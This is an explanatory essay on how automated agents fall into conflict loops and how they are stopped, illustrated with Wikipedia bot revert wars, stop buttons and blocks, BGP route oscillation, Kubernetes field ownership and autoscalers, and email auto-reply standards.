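Wikipedia editors can't excuse an edit war by arguing that their version was right. This principle suits automated agents, since two agents that keep undoing each other's work may both be doing exactly what their operators asked. Administrators can impose a one-revert limit, sometimes over a week or a month, or forbid reverts altogether. But Wikipedia's software doesn't detect breaches, so somebody has to notice and report them.

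Removing obvious vandalism is exempt from the rule, but some anti-vandalism bots have stricter limits. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot doesn't revert the same user on the same page more than once a day, unless the page is on a special list. ChenzwBot reverts a user only once per article. Salebot has the same limit, but it may revert the user again if another contributor has done so in the meantime.

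These caps let people overrule a bot that makes a mistake. ClueBot NG's operators set it to misclassify no more than 0.1 percent of constructive edits, and at that setting it catches about 40 percent of vandalism. According to its user page, anyone it reverts by mistake should make the edit again, and the cap normally lets the second attempt stand for the rest of the day. However, a vandal can also repeat an edit, and a person then has to remove it. With a higher limit on mistakes, the bot would catch more vandalism (about 55 percent at its earlier limit of 0.25 percent), but it would be more important that people could overrule it this way.

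A cap also has to cover attempts that differ slightly. Automoderator, another Wikimedia tool that reverts suspected vandalism, already avoided reverting someone who had directly undone one of its edits. But if the person made a slightly different edit, it could keep reverting them indefinitely. In late 2024, developers added a setting that lets a wiki's administrators limit how often Automoderator may revert the same user on a page in 24 hours. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement a limit and configuration for same-user-same-page reverts in Automoderator* records a test with the limit set to one, after which the developer saw no further reverts.

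### Stop buttons and blocks

If a bot is causing serious trouble, Wikipedia's bot policy advises editors to try the bot's stop button and then talk to the operator. If it has no button, or the matter is urgent, they can ask an administrator to block it. They must tell the operator about the request.

A stop button often works through a page that the bot checks while it runs. An administrator can turn off ClueBot NG, for example, by changing a page to "False". Other editors have to report the problem on a noticeboard. The policy describes such controls as useful in some circumstances but doesn't require them. Operators remain responsible for their bots even if other people can control them.

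Letting anyone use a bot's stop button would speed up the response, but a vandal could switch off an anti-vandalism bot before vandalizing pages. Restricting the button to administrators prevents this but slows the response. At 20 edits a minute, a faulty bot could make 600 more bad edits in every extra half hour. A sensible compromise would be to let any established editor pause a bot on one page, but let only administrators stop it everywhere.

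A stop button fails if the bot doesn't check it, but a block works whatever the bot's program does, because Wikipedia's software refuses edits from the account. The text string that first halted TomWikiAssist soon stopped working, but the block still kept the bot from editing articles.

Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval, goes beyond its approved task or breaks the bot policy. A block stops everything the account does, including tasks that are working properly. Operators can limit this disruption by using a separate account for each task, which the policy suggests as an option. They must also make sure that a new bot stops editing if it gets logged out. Otherwise its edits would come from outside its account, so they would be hard to identify and a block on the account might not stop them.

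### Testing the controls on real loops

The notebook *Exploring the pages with the most reverts per page*, which accompanies Geiger and Halfaker's study, gives dates for some of the longest exchanges between bots. The dates allow an estimate of what each control would have done.

Geiger and Halfaker write that AnomieBOT and CyberBot II reverted each other for four days on the article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations, but in their data the exchange lasted 5.2 days. The two bots made 41 reverts between them, with an average gap of about 3.1 hours.

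The table compares this case with four other exchanges. The last column shows the most reverts that could have occurred over the same period if each bot had been limited to one revert per page in any 24 hours.

| Bots | Reverts on one page | Duration | Average gap | Most possible under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArthurBot and Mjbmrbot | 13 | 1 hour 46 minutes | 9 minutes | 2 |
| 28bot and AnomieBOT | 15 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 |
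| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | 41 | 5.2 days | 3.1 hours | 12 |
| ListeriaBot and Yobot | 39 | 116 days | 3 days | 39 |
| FrescoBot and Mathbot | 41 | 909 days | 23 days | 41 |

A limit of 20 edits a minute would not have prevented any of these exchanges, because even the fastest involved only one revert every nine minutes. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II made 396 reverts across all 15 affected pages, a number that one bot could make in 20 minutes without exceeding the limit. A general speed limit low enough to interrupt their loop would have made both bots useless for their ordinary work.

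The three-revert rule would have helped only slightly. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II each averaged about four reverts a day on the worst page, one more than the rule allows. Even if software had enforced it, the rule would have permitted up to 36 of the 41 reverts.

A cap of one revert per day would have reduced the total on that page to 12 at most, or about eight if the exchange had lasted the four days given in the paper. But it might also have left the article worse for readers. If AnomieBOT had repaired the reference and CyberBot II had broken it again three hours later, AnomieBOT would have had to wait another 21 hours to repair it again. The reference would have been broken for about 21 hours a day, compared with about half the time without a cap if the reverts were evenly spaced.

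Daily caps also fail to stop slow loops. With their 44-day cycle, neither Mathbot nor FrescoBot would have exceeded a limit of one revert a day, or even one a month. A cap can limit an agent in a regular loop only if the cap's time window is longer than the interval between that agent's own reverts.

### Stopping at the second undo

A better rule for these cases would be that an agent about to undo the same change to the same item a second time leaves the item alone and reports the conflict to a person. On the Central African Republic article, AnomieBOT would have restored the reference once, then stopped after CyberBot II removed it again. The exchange would have ended after two reverts, about six hours after the first repair at the average pace.

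The same rule would have worked for Mathbot and FrescoBot because it counts repetitions instead of measuring speed. Mathbot would have stopped after about six weeks. The agent needs a record that goes back far enough to include its earlier revert, which Wikipedia's page history already provides.

An earlier warning might also have limited the trouble between AnomieBOT and CyberBot II. The two bots reverted each other on seven other pages, in records in the notebook that begin on 23 April 2016, ten weeks before the exchange on the Central African Republic article. It is unclear from the notebook whether the same bug caused those early reverts. If so, a report in April could have led the operator to fix it before July.

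Stopping an exchange can leave the wrong version in place. If AnomieBOT had stopped first, the reference would have stayed broken until a person repaired it. If CyberBot II alone had followed the rule, the exchange would have ended one revert later with the reference intact. The report should therefore go to both operators and show both versions.

Pausing AnomieBOT on that item would also be better than shutting it down everywhere, since other pages still needed its repairs. If the same two agents conflict on several items, somebody with authority over both should decide which task to stop.

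The rule would also interrupt much useful work, such as the redirect repairs by Xqbot and DarknessBot, unless it considered what prompted each change. The count should therefore restart after a new rename, decision or other outside event that justifies the change. Another bot's revert should not count as such an event, because each revert in a loop would then restart the count and the rule would not stop the loop.

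Repeated vandalism needs different treatment because leaving the latest version in place would reward vandals who persist. An anti-vandalism agent that reaches its limit could send the edit to a person at once or have a separately designed agent review it. Salebot's exception is similar, since another contributor's revert is some independent evidence that the first revert was right. In a company's fleet, the second agent would need different rules or evidence, because a copy of the first would probably repeat its mistake.

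## Settling conflicts and removing their cause

A halted revert loop will start again if both bots resume with the same programs and tasks. To settle the conflict, somebody has to decide what the page should contain, then change a program, a task or the page itself so that the bots stop undoing each other's edits. On Wikipedia, this has sometimes taken a single message to an operator and sometimes months of argument among dozens of people.

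### Where to take a complaint

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the right place for a complaint depends on the problem.

| Problem | Where to take it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A minor fault, complaint or suggestion | The operator's talk page | The operator corrects the bot |
| Serious damage that is still going on | The stop button, or the administrators' noticeboard if there is no button or the matter is urgent | Somebody halts the bot |
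| A bot doing more than editors agreed to | The operator, then mediation or another form of dispute resolution | The operator narrows the task |
| A task that editors may no longer want | The bots' noticeboard | The Bot Approvals Group re-examines its approval |
| An operator's conduct | Wikipedia's ordinary dispute resolution | Restrictions on the operator |

Most complaints should go to the operator first, because the operator can change the program. Operators must answer promptly and civilly as a condition of running a bot. They may also take reports by email or on outside sites such as GitHub, but these can't replace a page on Wikipedia, because GitHub requires a separate account and an email can reveal the sender's identity.

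Operators can also appeal on the bots' noticeboard if the group has refused a request. When the group re-examines a task, it can withdraw or restrict the approval, and it can also have the bot's flag removed. Losing the flag is a fairly mild penalty, but it puts the bot's edits back in the default list of recent changes, where many more people will see them.

The group's members can also mediate between an operator and other editors, but they have no authority over operators.

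These routes work best when one bot is clearly at fault. In a loop, both bots may be doing what the group approved. Withdrawing either approval would end the loop, but someone must first decide which bot's version of the page is better.

### The dispute over Mathbot's lists

Mathbot's lists of mathematical topics caused a dispute that was much harder to settle than its loop with FrescoBot over link format. The lists linked not only to articles but also to redirects and disambiguation pages, which help readers choose between subjects with the same name, such as Mercury the planet and mercury the metal. Volunteers in WikiProject Mathematics, which looks after mathematics articles, used the complete lists to coordinate their work.

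English Wikipedia's guidelines discourage direct links to redirects and disambiguation pages. Members of another group, WikiProject Disambiguation, ran several bots that replaced such links. Whenever these bots changed a link to a redirect in one of the lists, Mathbot put the original back at its next update.

According to Geiger and Halfaker, a member of the disambiguation group noticed the reverts and wrote to Mathbot's developer, who insisted that the links were useful and urged the other operators to make an exception for the lists. The operators objected that lists for mathematics editors belonged on the mathematics group's project pages, outside the encyclopedia's articles. The discussion moved to that group's talk page, then to a separate page with a straw poll, which editors advertised widely to bring in outsiders. Dozens of people took part, and for some of them the dispute became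 personal.

After about two months and 17,500 words, they agreed to split the lists. Mathbot would keep the lists among the articles within the guidelines and maintain separate lists on the mathematics group's project pages.

Either side's original proposal would also have ended the loop. The other bots could have skipped Mathbot's lists, or the complete lists could have moved to the project pages, which would have left those bots nothing to correct among the articles. People disagreed about whether a page in the encyclopedia could double as a working index for its editors, and the operators couldn't settle that by improving their code.

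The split worked because the two groups needed different things from the same page, and a single set of lists couldn't both follow the guidelines and include every redirect. Members of the disambiguation group had suggested something close to this solution early on, so much of the two months probably went into getting people to accept it. The discussion takes 70 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so if 30 people read all of it, they spent 35 hours in total on reading alone.

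By contrast, the loops between Mathbot and FrescoBot and between CyberBot II and AnomieBOT both ended once somebody told an operator, because the developers had no real disagreement about what the pages should contain.

Someone who finds a loop should show both operators the two versions of the page and ask which should stay. If the operators agree, one of them can change a program, perhaps that day. If they disagree, they should involve the people who use the page before the argument becomes personal.

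### Yobot and the Arbitration Committee

On 3 January 2017 the Arbitration Committee, Wikipedia's highest body for settling disputes, opened a case about Magioladitis, an administrator who operated a bot called Yobot. According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2017), the editor Ramaksoud2000 had complained that Magioladitis refused to follow the rule against purely cosmetic edits. Administrators had blocked Yobot 19 times since March 2009.

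Yobot had also exchanged 39 reverts with ListeriaBot on a single page, but the complaint was about how Yobot's operator had responded to the rule. The conflict was mainly about a bot, and repeated blocks had not resolved it.

The case closed in March with restrictions on Magioladitis's cosmetic editing and on unblocking Yobot. As an administrator, Magioladitis could lift blocks, and so could restart the bot after a colleague had stopped it. A stop control is much weaker if the operator can override it alone. Wikipedia's bot policy also doesn't require the approvals group to re-examine a bot after a set number of blocks. A fleet's rules could require a review after an agent is stopped a second time for the same reason, which would have brought a case like Yobot's to a decision years earlier.

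The committee also tried to address causes other than the operator's conduct. The Signpost (2017) reported that it encouraged editors to clarify what "cosmetic" meant and reconsider how far the restrictions should extend. It asked the developers of AutoWikiBrowser, a tool for making repetitive edits, to consider technical ways to prevent unwanted changes, though it had no direct authority over them. It advised the Bot Approvals Group to check that new tasks were clearly defined and would "resist scope creep", the gradual expansion of a task beyond its original limits.

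The dispute continued after the case closed. In Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Magioladitis 2*, one of the parties wrote that editors had lost patience and barred Magioladitis from discussing the cosmetic-edit rule, with narrow exceptions. The same party wrote that Magioladitis had made rapid, bot-like edits from a personal account while a task for Yobot was awaiting approval.

A second case closed on 4 September 2017, eight months after the first had opened. The committee indefinitely banned Magioladitis from making purely cosmetic edits, except as part of approved bot tasks, according to Wikipedia's index of arbitration decisions.

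If the party described the edits from the personal account correctly, they show why a fleet needs someone with authority over operators as well as agents. Stopping an agent achieves little if its operator can do the same work through another account.

### How long conflicts go unnoticed

Geiger and Halfaker found that every conflict they examined had already been resolved by Wikipedians, but this shows only that editors eventually dealt with the known conflicts. The researchers add that this took a long time in rare cases, as it did with Mathbot and FrescoBot.

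The researchers could also recognise resolved conflicts more easily, because they relied partly on talk-page complaints to interpret the edits. A loop that nobody noticed would have left no complaint, and both bots' edit summaries might have described routine work. Of the 3,007 reverts in the researchers' lower estimate of conflict, 962 matched none of the patterns they had written. Some of these could belong to unreported loops, including ones that ended only because an operator retired a bot.

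Even a complete list of resolved conflicts can mislead readers about those still running. Suppose 100 loops start every year, of which 99 last five days and one lasts 909 days, as the loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot did. Someone who read the files on finished loops would find that 99 percent had ended within a week. But the one long loop would add 909 days of conflict a year, compared with 495 for all the short ones combined. On an average day, about four loops would be running, including two or three long ones.

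The real proportions are unknown, but the same effect will occur in any fleet where some loops last much longer than others. To count the conflicts running now, an operator should search the logs, because past complaints will mostly describe conflicts that people found quickly.

It is still reasonable to credit Wikipedia's editors with resolving conflicts once they knew about them. The evidence that they found conflicts promptly is weaker, especially for slow loops that made no visible difference to readers.

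### Storing the links once

Until 2013, every Wikipedia article had its own list of interwiki links, and dozens of bots maintained these lists. Wikipedia's largest redesign of shared data then eliminated that work.

If a subject had articles in 20 languages and an editor renamed the English one, bots had to correct the link to it in the other 19. If another editor reversed the rename, bots had to change all 19 links back. Two decisions by people could therefore produce 19 apparent conflicts between bots.

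Having many copies also made real conflicts possible. Suppose the English article linked to one French article and the Japanese article linked to another. A bot that relied on the English list could change the Japanese list to match, while a bot that relied on the Japanese list did the opposite, even though both were designed to make the lists agree.

Wikidata replaced these lists with a single entry for each subject, which records the title of the matching article in every language. For a subject covered in 20 languages, one list of 20 titles took the place of 380 separate links. After a rename, only one title has to change.

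The old links stayed in articles when Wikidata took over. The new software could read both the central entry and any links left in an article, so editors could remove the old ones gradually without breaking anything. But removing a duplicate link made no visible difference to the page, and English Wikipedia had long discouraged edits of that kind. Before the change, editors discussed the problem in Wikipedia's *Wikidata interwiki RFC* ("request for comment", a public discussion).

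In a 6 February comment on The Signpost (2013), an editor called Jarry1250 wrote that people were afraid to remove links because a bot that hadn't been updated for Wikidata might put them back. Jarry1250 expected English Wikipedia to let editors remove links without making other changes only if an article had very many of them, probably more than 50.

That restriction apparently never came into force. An editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:Wikidata/Archive 1* says that a well-publicised discussion produced no agreement to limit removals. The main worry was that the edits would flood people's watchlists, the pages that show editors recent changes to articles they follow. The same editor says that a separate proposal to lock the accounts of any bots that kept adding links in the old way had such overwhelming support that the discussion closed within 14 hours.

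Locking those accounts dealt with a conflict that removing the links could not have ended. A bot that added missing links and a bot that removed redundant ones would have kept undoing each other's edits. Someone had to stop the older bots or change their programs before the removals could last.

### Addbot's removal of the old links

On 14 February 2013, Adam Shoreland requested approval for Addbot to remove the links from English Wikipedia. The bot would check whether Wikidata had an entry for an article, then remove only the links that also appeared in that entry. Members of the Bot Approvals Group discussed the request and approved a full run within two days.

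Shoreland also sought approval from other language editions and from Wikidata's editors. Many editions' approval groups agreed, and a global approval covered wikis too small to have their own group. Shoreland tracked these approvals on a central page that also listed when and where the bot would run, so other operators could learn of the plan before their bots' work began to disappear.

Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot undid 146,614 edits that other bots had made to English Wikipedia, or about 7,000 a day. Geiger and Halfaker open their paper with mock horror at this "rampage", then explain that the bot did what editors had asked and met no major objections.

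Other bots joined the work. In April, an editor, Hazard-SJ, asked to run one that could catch links Addbot had missed. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Hazard-Bot 18* (2013), a commenter pointed out that Addbot and another bot already did this. The commenter asked what would happen if two bots tried to edit a page at once, but expected no problem if they were only removing links. That was a sound judgement about loops, since both bots would leave a page alone once its redundant links were gone.

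The current bot policy makes the new arrangement permanent. Bots that maintain interwiki links should add them on Wikidata unless the task can't be done there, for example because a link must point to a particular section of an article. They may remove a link from an English article only if Wikidata already has it.

A redesign like this takes a lot of work, so it doesn't suit every loop. Mathbot and FrescoBot needed only a small change to one program. A central record becomes worthwhile when many agents maintain copies of the same information, because each new copy can end up different from the rest. For example, a company whose sales, billing and support agents each keep a customer's address could have them all read one record and decide which agents may change it.

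### Why reverts peaked in 2013

Bot-bot reverts peaked in 2013 in all seven Wikipedia editions that Geiger and Halfaker studied. In English articles, they rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016. On Chinese Wikipedia, they fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 675 in 2015 and 196 in 2016.

The peak came largely from the repair, because removing a link that another bot had added could count as a revert. A manager who judged the fleet by reverts alone would have concluded that it was going badly wrong in March 2013, and might have stopped Addbot halfway through. A fleet's monitoring system should therefore have a record of planned migrations, so that it can count their reverts separately while still checking them for mistakes.

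Addbot's figure of 146,614 undone edits in under three weeks exceeds the 99,694 reverts counted in English articles for all of 2013. The larger figure may include pages other than articles, or count several earlier edits undone by a single removal, but Geiger and Halfaker don't explain the difference. Subtracting one figure from the other would therefore not give a valid estimate of how many reverts had other causes.

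Both figures leave out some of Addbot's work, because removing an article's links did not count as a revert if someone had changed the rest of the article since the links first appeared.

The fall after 2013 is also weaker evidence of success than it looks. The English total for 2016 was only 2 percent below the total for 2010, before Wikidata existed. Most of the fall happened because the removal was finished.

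The decline was steeper in Chinese (99 percent) than in English (87 percent), probably because the reverts came from a different mix of tasks. Over the whole period studied, work on interwiki links accounted for about 89 percent of bot-bot reverts in Chinese articles but only 49 percent in English ones. Another 45 percent of the English reverts came from repairing double redirects, which bots still had to do whenever editors renamed articles.

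On English Wikipedia, the median time before one bot undid another's edit also rose, from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that the increase may reflect both the removal of old links and a decline in conflicts as Wikipedia's editions developed stronger rules for bots. The median times alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

A better reason to think the redesign worked is that it removed the lists of interwiki links from articles, so two bots could no longer keep changing the same list.

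### Whether the conflicts moved to Wikidata

Wikidata may have moved some of these conflicts to its central entries instead of ending them. People and bots can still disagree about which French article matches an English one, and two bots could replace each other's choice there. Neither 2017 study covered Wikidata, so neither can show how often this happens.

The trouble Wikidata's bots had with an overloaded query service doesn't answer the question either, because it didn't depend on bots undoing each other's edits.

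Wikidata keeps a public history of each entry, so researchers could search it for loops as they searched Wikipedia. They would need to compare each link separately, because an entry also holds other facts about its subject.

If two bots make conflicting changes to a link on Wikidata, the changes affect every edition that uses the entry, so one mistake can now reach far more readers. But the conflict is also easier to find, and people have to correct it only once, because it involves one record instead of as many as 20 lists.

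## How other automated systems prevent the same loops

Wikidata removed a cause of conflict by replacing up to 20 lists with one record. That fix requires someone with the authority to redesign the shared data, and many automated systems have no such person. The internet's networks belong to thousands of competing organisations, and email and telephone systems connect strangers. Engineers in these fields have dealt with similar loops in other ways.

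### Networks that keep changing routes

The internet consists of separately run networks (about 75,000 in 2023), which belong to internet providers, companies, universities and others. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which destinations they can reach. A network announces the route it is currently using, and a neighbour may then send traffic that way. A network's operator may rank a longer route above a shorter one because it is cheaper.

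*Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing* (Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin, 2000) showed that some combinations of rankings make networks change routes forever, even in very simple layouts. Engineers had widely believed that route choices would always settle.

Three networks are enough to create a loop. In one example, A, B and C each have a direct link to a destination, but A prefers to go through C, C through B, and B through A. Each uses its direct link if its preferred route isn't available. None accepts a route through more than one other network, so A can go through C only while C is using its own direct link. The table shows one full cycle of this example, which comes from Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan (2005), *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence*.

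| Step | What happens | A's route | B's route | C's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Direct | Through A | Direct |
| 1 | A switches to its favourite route | Through C | Through A (now broken) | Direct |
| 2 | B falls back on its own link | Through C | Direct | Direct |
| 3 | C switches to its favourite route | Through C (now broken) | Direct | Through B |
| 4 | A falls back on its own link | Direct | Direct | Through B |
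| 5 | B switches to its favourite route | Direct | Through A | Through B (now broken) |
| 6 | C falls back on its own link | Direct | Through A | Direct |

After six changes the networks are back where they started. In the terms of the earlier model, they have no shared resting state. If A stays on its direct link, B goes through A, so C has to use its direct link, and A then prefers to go through C. If A goes through C instead, C must be using its direct link, and B's best available route is its own direct link. C then prefers to go through B, which breaks A's route.

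With only two networks, the outcome can depend on timing. Suppose A and B each prefer to go through the other. If A switches first, it goes through B while B keeps its direct link, and both can stay that way. But if both switch at the same moment, neither has a direct route for the other to use, so both switch back, and the cycle can repeat. A test that let only one network act at a time would never show this loop.

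### Why slowing or checking the routes isn't enough

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, called the general pattern a "dispute wheel", a ring of networks in which each ranks a route through the next one at least as high as a route of its own that avoids the ring. They proved that if the rankings contain no dispute wheel, the routes always settle, and in only one possible arrangement. This remains true if links fail.

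A dispute wheel doesn't always cause an endless loop. In one example, the routes can eventually settle, but may oscillate for any length of time first. Another example has a stable arrangement until a single link fails, and then has none. RussBot and Cydebot had a similar weakness, since their rules were compatible until an administrator changed one page and forgot to change another.

Varadhan and colleagues suggested that networks could publish their rankings in a registry, which could check them for unsafe combinations. However, many companies keep their rankings secret. Griffin and colleagues proved that, even with complete information, deciding whether a stable arrangement exists is NP-complete, so in practice the work can grow extremely fast as the number of networks increases. A registry would also have to repeat the check whenever a link failed or an operator changed a ranking.

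Another possible remedy is route flap dampening, in which a network temporarily ignores a route that changes too often. Griffin and colleagues concluded that this would only make the oscillation run in "slow motion". It also wouldn't give administrators enough information to find the cause. A limit on how often bots may edit has the same two faults.

### The Gao and Rexford conditions

A better remedy restricts what each network may prefer. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, based their restrictions on the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Two peers carry traffic between their own customers without charging each other. Gao and Rexford proved that routes will settle under three conditions:

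1. Every network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
2. A network tells its providers and peers only about its own addresses and its customers' routes. It tells its customers about all its routes.
3. No network is its own indirect provider. If A is a provider of B and B is a provider of C, then C can't be a provider of A.

The proof goes through the networks in two passes. The first starts at the destination and moves up from customers to providers. Any network that can reach the destination through a customer will choose such a route, and which one it chooses depends only on its customers' choices, which this pass has already settled. Because of the third condition, the pass never returns to a network it has already covered.

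The second pass moves down from providers to customers and covers the networks that have no customer route. Each network's choice depends on its providers, whose choices have already settled, and on its peers. Peers with a customer route settled during the first pass, and the second condition prevents the rest from announcing their routes to other peers, so their later changes can't affect the network. After the second pass, every network's choice has settled.

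Real networks don't act in this order, but Gao and Rexford showed that they reach the same result in any order, as long as every network keeps getting a chance to update its choice.

The conditions also rule out the loop among A, B and C. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three. A may prefer C's route to its own direct link only if C is also its customer. For the loop to form, B must likewise be C's customer, and A must be B's. That would make A its own indirect provider, which the third condition forbids. At least one of the three must therefore keep its direct link, and the other two can then settle on stable routes.

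### What the conditions ask of networks

The first two conditions require no coordination. A network can follow them without revealing its rankings, and it may rank the routes through its customers in any order. It also has a financial reason to comply, because it doesn't have to pay a customer to carry traffic.

Checking the third condition, unlike the others, requires looking at more than one network. Gao and Rexford proposed a registry that lists only each network's providers. Searching it for cycles is quick, even for the 11,500 networks and 30,000 links researchers had counted by spring 2001.

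Backup links need some cooperation too. Two networks may agree to carry each other's traffic if their usual connections fail, and other networks should rank any route that uses a backup link below all ordinary routes. But a distant network can't tell that a route includes a backup link unless the announcement carries a label, so neighbouring networks have to agree on a label.

Changes in contracts also need care. Suppose a customer and its provider swap roles. If the old customer reconfigures its routers first, both networks will briefly announce all their routes to each other, and they could start to oscillate like the two networks described earlier. Gao and Rexford showed that this can't happen if the old provider goes first. An operator who changes two agents' mandates should likewise check the period when only one of them has changed.

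Some contracts don't fit the three conditions well. Feamster and colleagues describe a case from 2001, when the provider PSINet ended its peering agreement with another network, AboveNet. To reach PSINet's customers again, AboveNet bought a limited service from Verio, which already peered with PSINet. Treating AboveNet as a customer would have obliged Verio to prefer AboveNet's routes, even where Verio had better ones.

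The same researchers proved that if every network can rank routes independently and hide any route from any neighbour, guaranteeing stability essentially requires networks to rank routes by length. Operators who want more freedom than that have to accept some common restriction or give up the guarantee.

### Whether networks still follow the rule

Most networks still prefer their customers' routes, but less consistently than they used to. Kastanakis's *20 Years of Inferring Interdomain Routing Policies* repeated a 2003 study and found that preferences matched business relationships in 83 percent of cases, compared with an average of more than 99 percent in the original. The newer figure ranged from 39 to 99 percent between networks. The internet has also become less hierarchical. Links between peers grew from 13 percent of known links in 1998 to 69 percent in 2023.

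Networks that break the customer-first ranking lose the guarantee that routes will settle, but their routes may still settle, so these figures don't mean that 17 percent of routes are oscillating. The paper behind the article, *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023), describes the ranking as necessary for routes to settle, but Gao and Rexford proved only that their conditions are sufficient.

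It is also hard to say how much trouble the rule has prevented. In 2002, Griffin and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether conflicting rankings had caused any of the instability engineers had observed. Gao and Rexford thought networks might have avoided endless loops because most already followed something like their conditions for business reasons. That is plausible but difficult to test, because it explains why a problem did not occur.

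### Field ownership in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of computers, called a cluster. Operators describe what they want, such as three running copies of a website, in records called objects. Programs called controllers compare the cluster with these records and make changes until the two match.

LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) lists command-line tools, deployment software, autoscalers and built-in controllers among the programs that may change the same record. Suppose a deployment tool resets a website to three copies, as its configuration file requires, and an autoscaler raises the number to seven because the site is busy. The two programs could keep reversing each other's changes for as long as traffic stayed high.

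To reveal such conflicts, Kubernetes can record which program manages each field of an object. As Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains, a program that uses this system submits only the fields it cares about, along with its name. If it tries to change a field that another program manages, the server refuses the request and reports a conflict. The program, or its operator, then has three options:

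- Force the change, which also takes the field away from its previous managers.
- Leave the field out of future requests and give up any claim to it.
- Accept the current value and become a joint manager of the field.

Because ownership applies to individual fields, two programs can often work on the same object without interfering. Strimzi (2026), a project that runs the messaging software Kafka on Kubernetes, gives an example in which a second program adds a note to an object that Strimzi's software already manages and, in the same request, repeats Strimzi's existing note unchanged. Kubernetes doesn't treat this as a conflict, and the two programs become joint managers of the repeated note.

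The protection has large gaps. The server never rejects an ordinary update because of ownership. It makes the change and records the updating program as the new manager. The documentation also strongly recommends that controllers always force changes to objects they own and manage, because they may not be able to resolve conflicts themselves. If two controllers both treat the same object as their own and follow this advice, they will still undo each other's changes.

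Strimzi's software is slightly more careful. According to a Strimzi post that API Evangelist republished, the software first tries to make a change without force. If the server reports a conflict, the software logs the error and then forces the change. Two programs built this way could still loop, but each round would leave a record of the conflict, so nobody would have to infer it from the values, as researchers did with Wikipedia's bots.

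Handing a field from one manager to another can also go wrong. Suppose an operator turns on an autoscaler for a website with three copies and immediately deletes the number of copies from the configuration file, so that the file and the autoscaler won't keep overwriting each other. If the autoscaler hasn't yet taken over the field, the deletion leaves it without a manager, and Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy. The website could lose two-thirds of its capacity. The simplest safe method is to leave the number in the file until the server reports a conflict, which shows that the autoscaler has taken over. An operator who doesn't want to wait can have a temporary manager hold the field.

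### Two autoscalers and one measure

Ownership can't prevent a conflict between programs that change different fields. Kubernetes' *Autoscaling Workloads* describes a horizontal autoscaler, which changes how many copies of a program are running, and a vertical one, which changes how much processor time or memory each copy reserves. Neither overwrites the other's setting, but each affects what the other measures.

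Gardener's *Shoot Pod Autoscaling Best Practices*, a guide from a project that manages Kubernetes clusters, gives the horizontal autoscaler's formula:

new number of copies = current number × (current measurement / target), rounded up

The measurement is often utilisation, the processor time a copy uses divided by the amount it reserves. The vertical autoscaler adjusts the reservation to match use, with a default safety margin of 15 percent, so if demand is steady, utilisation returns to about 1/1.15, or 87 percent.

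Suppose a program needs four processors in total, with the work split evenly among its copies, and the horizontal autoscaler has a target of 50 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that the vertical autoscaler finishes adjusting before the horizontal one acts again.

| Copies | Processors used by each | Processors reserved by each | Utilisation | Next number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 87% | 7 |
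| 7 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 87% | 13 |
| 13 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 87% | 23 |

The number of copies keeps rising until it reaches a limit, even though the amount of work hasn't changed. Adding copies would normally reduce utilisation, but the vertical autoscaler shrinks the reservations each time, which brings utilisation back to 87 percent. Real autoscalers have delays and minimum settings that would alter the numbers. The horizontal autoscaler also ignores differences of up to about 10 percent from its target, but 87 percent is too far from the target of 50 for that to stop the rise.

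*Known limitations*, in the vertical autoscaler's documentation, warns operators not to use the vertical and horizontal autoscalers together on the same processor or memory measure. Operators can instead have one respond to memory use and the other to processor use, or have the horizontal autoscaler follow another measure, such as the number of requests waiting.

Gardener offers another solution for operators who need both autoscalers to use the same measure. The horizontal autoscaler can target a fixed amount of use per copy, such as one processor, instead of a percentage of the reservation. In the example, it would then keep four copies regardless of how much each reserved, and the vertical autoscaler would adjust the reservations and stop. This passes the check from the earlier model because one agent no longer affects the other's results.

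### Automatic replies to automatic replies

Two email programs can loop without changing any shared record. Suppose two colleagues turn on automatic replies before going on holiday, and one emails the other just before leaving. The second colleague's program replies, the first colleague's program answers that reply, and so on. At one reply a minute, the programs would exchange about 20,000 messages in two weeks. A search for reverts would miss this loop because no message undoes another.

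Keith Moore's RFC 3834 (2004), an internet standards document on automatic responses to email, uses labels to prevent these loops. An automatic reply should include the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" in its header, the part of a message that mail programs read. Other automatic mail, such as a scheduled report, can use the value "auto-generated". A program that sends automatic replies should not reply to a message that has either label.

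Labelling stops the loop only if one program adds the label and the other checks for it. If the first colleague's program follows the standard but the second's neither adds labels nor checks for them, the first will receive an unlabelled message each time and answer it.

The standard therefore includes safeguards that don't depend on the other program. A holiday responder shouldn't send the same reply to the same person more than once in several days, and the recommended default is seven. In the example, the first colleague's program would reply once and then stop, which would end the loop. An automatic reply may also have an empty return address, so the other mail system has nowhere to send a response.

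Programs can follow these rules without having information about each other, agreeing on anything in advance or interpreting what a message says. Not replying is also usually harmless, since an automatic program doesn't need a notice that somebody is on holiday.

### Telephone features that clash

Telephone companies faced a broader version of the problem as they added services to ordinary calls. Engineers call it feature interaction, where one feature changes how another behaves. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) reviews the research.

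Call screening and call forwarding are a standard example of features that work correctly on their own but can conflict when combined. Suppose Ann's call screening blocks calls to Carl's number, and she calls Bob, who has forwarded his calls to Carl. If the call goes through, Ann reaches a number that her phone is supposed to block. If it doesn't, Bob's forwarding has failed.

Forwarding can also produce a true loop. If Bob forwards his calls to Carl, and Carl forwards his to Bob, a call to either could pass between them forever unless the network limits how many times it can be forwarded.

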